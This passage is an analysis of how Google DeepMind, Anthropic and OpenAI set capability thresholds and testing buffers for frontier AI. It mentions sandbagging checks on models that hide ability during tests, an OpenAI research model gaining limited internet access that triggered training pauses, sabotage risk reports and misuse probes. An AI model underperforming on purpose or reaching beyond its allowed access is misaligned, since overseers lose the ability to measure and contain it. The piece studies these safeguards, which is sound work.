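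Testing after a gain in ability has an advantage over a fixed schedule, since the tests become more frequent when progress speeds up. But it depends on somebody noticing the gain. Google DeepMind looks for gains after each round of post-training, using information such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. A narrow jump in hacking ability might hardly change those scores. The company says it may also run lighter versions of its early-warning evaluations at this stage. These would be more likely to catch such a jump, but the company does not require them.

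It also says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests the buffer is no longer adequate. It gives no figure for an adequate buffer, so outsiders cannot check whether the current one is still large enough.

### How far a model can move between tests

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how large a buffer would need to be. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the estimate from November 2026, they grow by a factor of 1.8 between tests three months apart and 3.2 between tests six months apart. A seven-month lead over the trend, like the one Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview in hacking, alone equals a factor of 3.8 at that rate.

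Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours and that the company sets its alarm at 20. One model scores just under 20 hours and passes. Three months later, a model on the trend scores 36 hours and sets off the alarm, less than three weeks before the trend reaches 40. A model seven months ahead of the trend would score 137 hours on the same test, so the company would learn on the same day that the model had passed both the alarm level and the danger level.

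The table shows how low the alarm would have to be set to prevent this. The last row assumes that a new safeguard takes nine months to build.

| What the buffer has to cover | Highest alarm, tests three months apart | Highest alarm, tests six months apart |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between tests | 22 hours | 13 hours |
| The gap and a seven-month lead | 5.8 hours | 3.3 hours |
| The gap, the lead and nine months of work | 1 hour | 35 minutes |

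The lead matters much more than the testing schedule. Testing twice as often multiplies the highest safe alarm by 1.8, while allowing for a seven-month lead divides it by 3.8. A 13-month lead, the top of Epoch AI's range, would lower the alarm in the second row to less than two hours, even with tests every three months.

An alarm set at one hour would have gone off for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and for every leading model since. An alarm this early suits safeguards that need a long lead time, but a company cannot use it to tell when the danger is close. Google DeepMind's rules let the company raise an alert threshold if a model that has reached it turns out to be far from the critical level. Raising the threshold makes the alarm more informative but shrinks the buffer. It would be sensible to set several alarms and start work on the safeguards that take longest to build at the earliest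 ones.

This calculation is only an illustration. Google DeepMind does not define its critical levels by time horizon, and Epoch AI measured the lead on an index of hacking benchmarks. A company can also start work on safeguards before any alarm goes off.

A late alarm does not necessarily lead to harm. If the company tests a model before release and finds that it has passed the critical level, it can withhold the model until the safeguards are ready. When the risk is misuse by customers, a small buffer therefore mainly delays the release. The buffer matters most for theft of the model's weights and for harm the model causes inside the company, because those dangers begin before release.

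### Google's models and the thresholds

Google's published results on hacking show its alert threshold working roughly as intended. According to the AI Agent Index, the company judged in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached either of the critical levels it then used for cyberattacks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a model assessed against the same two levels. The model was below both but had crossed the alert threshold for one of them, the level for helping human attackers. The tests for that level consisted of eight challenges covering reconnaissance, making and using tools, and avoiding detection.

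*Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, reports that this later model had also reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. The alert therefore gave Google a warning that lasted through at least one more model release. Google could not tell from the alert how much warning remained, because the threshold marks only one point below the critical level.

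Google DeepMind has changed its critical levels, which makes it harder to track how close models are to reaching them. In February 2025, the level for helping attackers required that a model could cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. By April 2026, it required that a model could give enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind had also dropped its separate level for attacks that a model carries out alone. The newer definition is closer to what people care about, but experts could more easily disagree about whether a model meets it.

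The level for AI research has changed in the same direction:

| Version | What a model must do to reach the level |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Be able to speed up AI research significantly, for example by tripling the pace of progress in algorithms |
| February 2025 | Be able to speed up AI progress substantially, or have done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate |
| April 2026 | Have sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |

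Under the latest wording, which sets no number, a model reaches the level only after it has sped up the company's progress, so any warning has to come from the alert threshold. Google DeepMind recommends much stronger protection against theft of the weights at this level than it does for misuse. If the pace of progress has already doubled by then, the company has half the time it expected to put that protection in place.

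Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, applies the framework to the company's newest model. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. This fits Google's internal estimate of an 80% time horizon of about nine minutes on its staff's tasks.

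Less than a month later, METR concluded that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. The two findings are compatible because they concern different companies. But if a rival's models improve twice as fast, Google faces pressure to catch up even though its own assessment raised no alarm. Google also assessed itself, whereas METR had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks.

Google's safeguards for Argon include filters that run while the model answers, monitoring after launch, and a trusted-access scheme called the Fairwind Program. Such schemes generally give vetted users abilities that a company withholds from others. For cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, Google tested how much harmful use its safeguards cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around them).

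Google also examined whether Argon recognised when it was being tested on weapons and deliberately did badly. All the buffer calculations depend on this check, because a model that hides part of its ability can score below the alert threshold while being above the critical level, and no testing schedule would reveal it.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

The other two companies also began with triggers based on compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Its October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. At today's pace, time horizons would grow by a factor of 3.2 over six months, compared with 1.8 over three. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from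 December 2023, had the tightest trigger, requiring tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

All of these triggers are based on the assumption that danger rises with effective compute, which was reasonable when most gains came from larger pretraining runs. Reasoning training and better scaffolds have since made effective compute much harder to estimate, because a developer has to measure how good a model is before it can convert the improvement into an equivalent amount of compute.

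Anthropic gets a different kind of margin by acting as if a model has crossed a threshold when it cannot rule that out. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports virology tests, tests by outside experts, and trials in which people used the model to plan how to acquire biological weapons. The company could not rule out that the model gave enough help to require the next level of protection, so it released Opus 4 under the stronger safeguards. Under this approach, uncertain test results lead to earlier action, which helps both when abilities jump and when tests measure them poorly. But the approach works only if the safeguards are ready by then, as they were for Opus 4.

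Anthropic has also practised for thresholds its models had not reached. Its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* assessed the risk that Opus 4 might deliberately cause a catastrophe, although the company had concluded that the model was below the AI research threshold that would require such a report. METR reviewed the work. Anthropic finished the report on 26 October 2025, using evidence up to 20 August. If the best models' horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about half in that time, so a careful review alone uses up a good part of the margin.

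Anthropic's October 2024 policy also set a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which a model would cross by compressing two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times as fast as before is close to that factor of two, but the figures are not directly comparable. METR compared the current pace with that of a more recent period and attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. It also measured progress by benchmark scores, while Anthropic's threshold used effective compute.

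A threshold of this kind is a poor way to detect a jump. METR needed about a year of scores to estimate the new pace, and the estimate was still rough. The company could have crossed the threshold months before anyone could confirm it.

OpenAI openly relies on continuity. In a 2025 essay, *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive at a single moment, but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It therefore releases models gradually and learns from each one how to make the next one safe. If progress were discontinuous, it wrote, the right course would be to treat today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power justifies, as it did with GPT-2 in 2019.

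Gradual release produces information only about the models that a company releases. OpenAI's most serious problems in 2026 arose before release, during training and testing. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Axios had reported that OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August.

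OpenAI has since removed live internet access from its frontier training and begun using its strongest models to test the containment continually. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. These reviews apply the gradual approach within the company, where a sudden gain would appear first.

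### What the companies would do after a jump

Under the 2024 framework, if a model set off the alarm before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would put further deployment or development on hold, or take additional steps, such as more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached a critical level without safeguards. In the February 2025 version, the response plan "may involve" a hold. The April 2026 version does not mention putting development on hold.

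The current rules still block Google from releasing a model that has reached a critical level until an internal body has reviewed a safety case and found the remaining risk acceptable. For AI research abilities, the same requirement covers high-risk uses inside the company. Development can continue without safeguards on how people use the model, as long as Google considers the weights adequately protected.

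Google DeepMind may decide on specific safeguards only when a model reaches a given capability level, because it cannot always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. This is sensible if the model has only just reached the level, but after a large jump the company would be designing safeguards for abilities it had never studied in a weaker form.

Google may also consider what other public models can do. If a competitor has already released a similar model with weak safeguards, Google's release adds less risk, and Google can accept weaker safeguards too. This reasoning is sound for each release on its own, but a jump in ability by the least careful developer could then lower the standard for everyone.

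OpenAI's April 2025 framework contained a stricter rule, which required the company to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. In 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. The pauses that autumn show that OpenAI can stop its largest projects, and a central system can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. However, the September pause lasted 11 days, which is enough to repair a leak in a sandbox but makes up for very little of a seven-month lead.

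Anthropic's response to Mythos Preview is the best evidence of how a company behaves when a model is too capable for its safeguards. Restricting access protected against misuse by customers, but it depended on Anthropic's willingness to give up sales for several months.

In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls the continuity premise "scary as all hell". He thinks it is reasonable to plan mainly for gradual progress but objects to having almost no plan for sudden progress. If an experiment at Google DeepMind suddenly produced a huge jump in abilities, he argues, the present plan would amount to raising the alarm. He wants the company to decide beforehand who may raise it, who must, and what happens next, because there would be little time and strong pressure to carry on.

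Mowshowitz also objects that, even if capabilities never jump, a model's behaviour can change abruptly once it becomes able to carry out a new strategy. A risk that has grown gradually can therefore take effect all at once. Early-warning evaluations measure a model's capabilities, so they would miss a change in how it tends to behave.

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) defend the framework, which they believe played a key role in getting Google to start developing safeguards well before it needed them. Their example is probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Adding probes to Google's products was complicated because they affect many parts of the system that runs the models, so an early start was particularly valuable.

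Shah and Farquhar also say that their team helped create the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index mainly to detect whether AI progress is accelerating. This answers part of the criticism, because a company that notices a faster pace can widen its buffers. But simulations by Ho and colleagues showed that detection takes months and is prone to false alarms. The index is also of little use against a jump confined to one field or a single unexpectedly strong model.

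In the interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah gave planning horizons ranging from three months to five years. A seven-month lead would wipe out the shortest but make little difference to the longest. The approach is therefore safest when the team starts early, as it did with probes, and weakest when it waits until a problem is a few months away.

Shah and Mowshowitz disagree most about whether companies should make firm commitments. Shah opposes them because research changes what the best action is. For example, a few years ago many researchers wanted to add more writing about AI alignment to the training data, and many now want to filter it out. Shah also doubts that a published promise binds a company that wants to escape it, and cites Anthropic, which weakened the wording of its early policy. The third version of the policy, released after the interview was recorded, mostly dropped the word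 "commitment". Shah would rather rely on outside evaluators who have good access to the company and publish their findings with some redactions.

Outside evaluation can show whether a company's buffer is adequate in normal times, but METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic suggest it would be slow in an emergency. Shah's objection also does not defeat Mowshowitz's narrower request, because a company can revise its safeguards as research changes and still have settled who has the authority to stop a training run. Google DeepMind's public rules have become less specific about authority. The February 2025 version named three internal councils that might approve a response plan, while the April 2026 version refers only to "the appropriate governance function".
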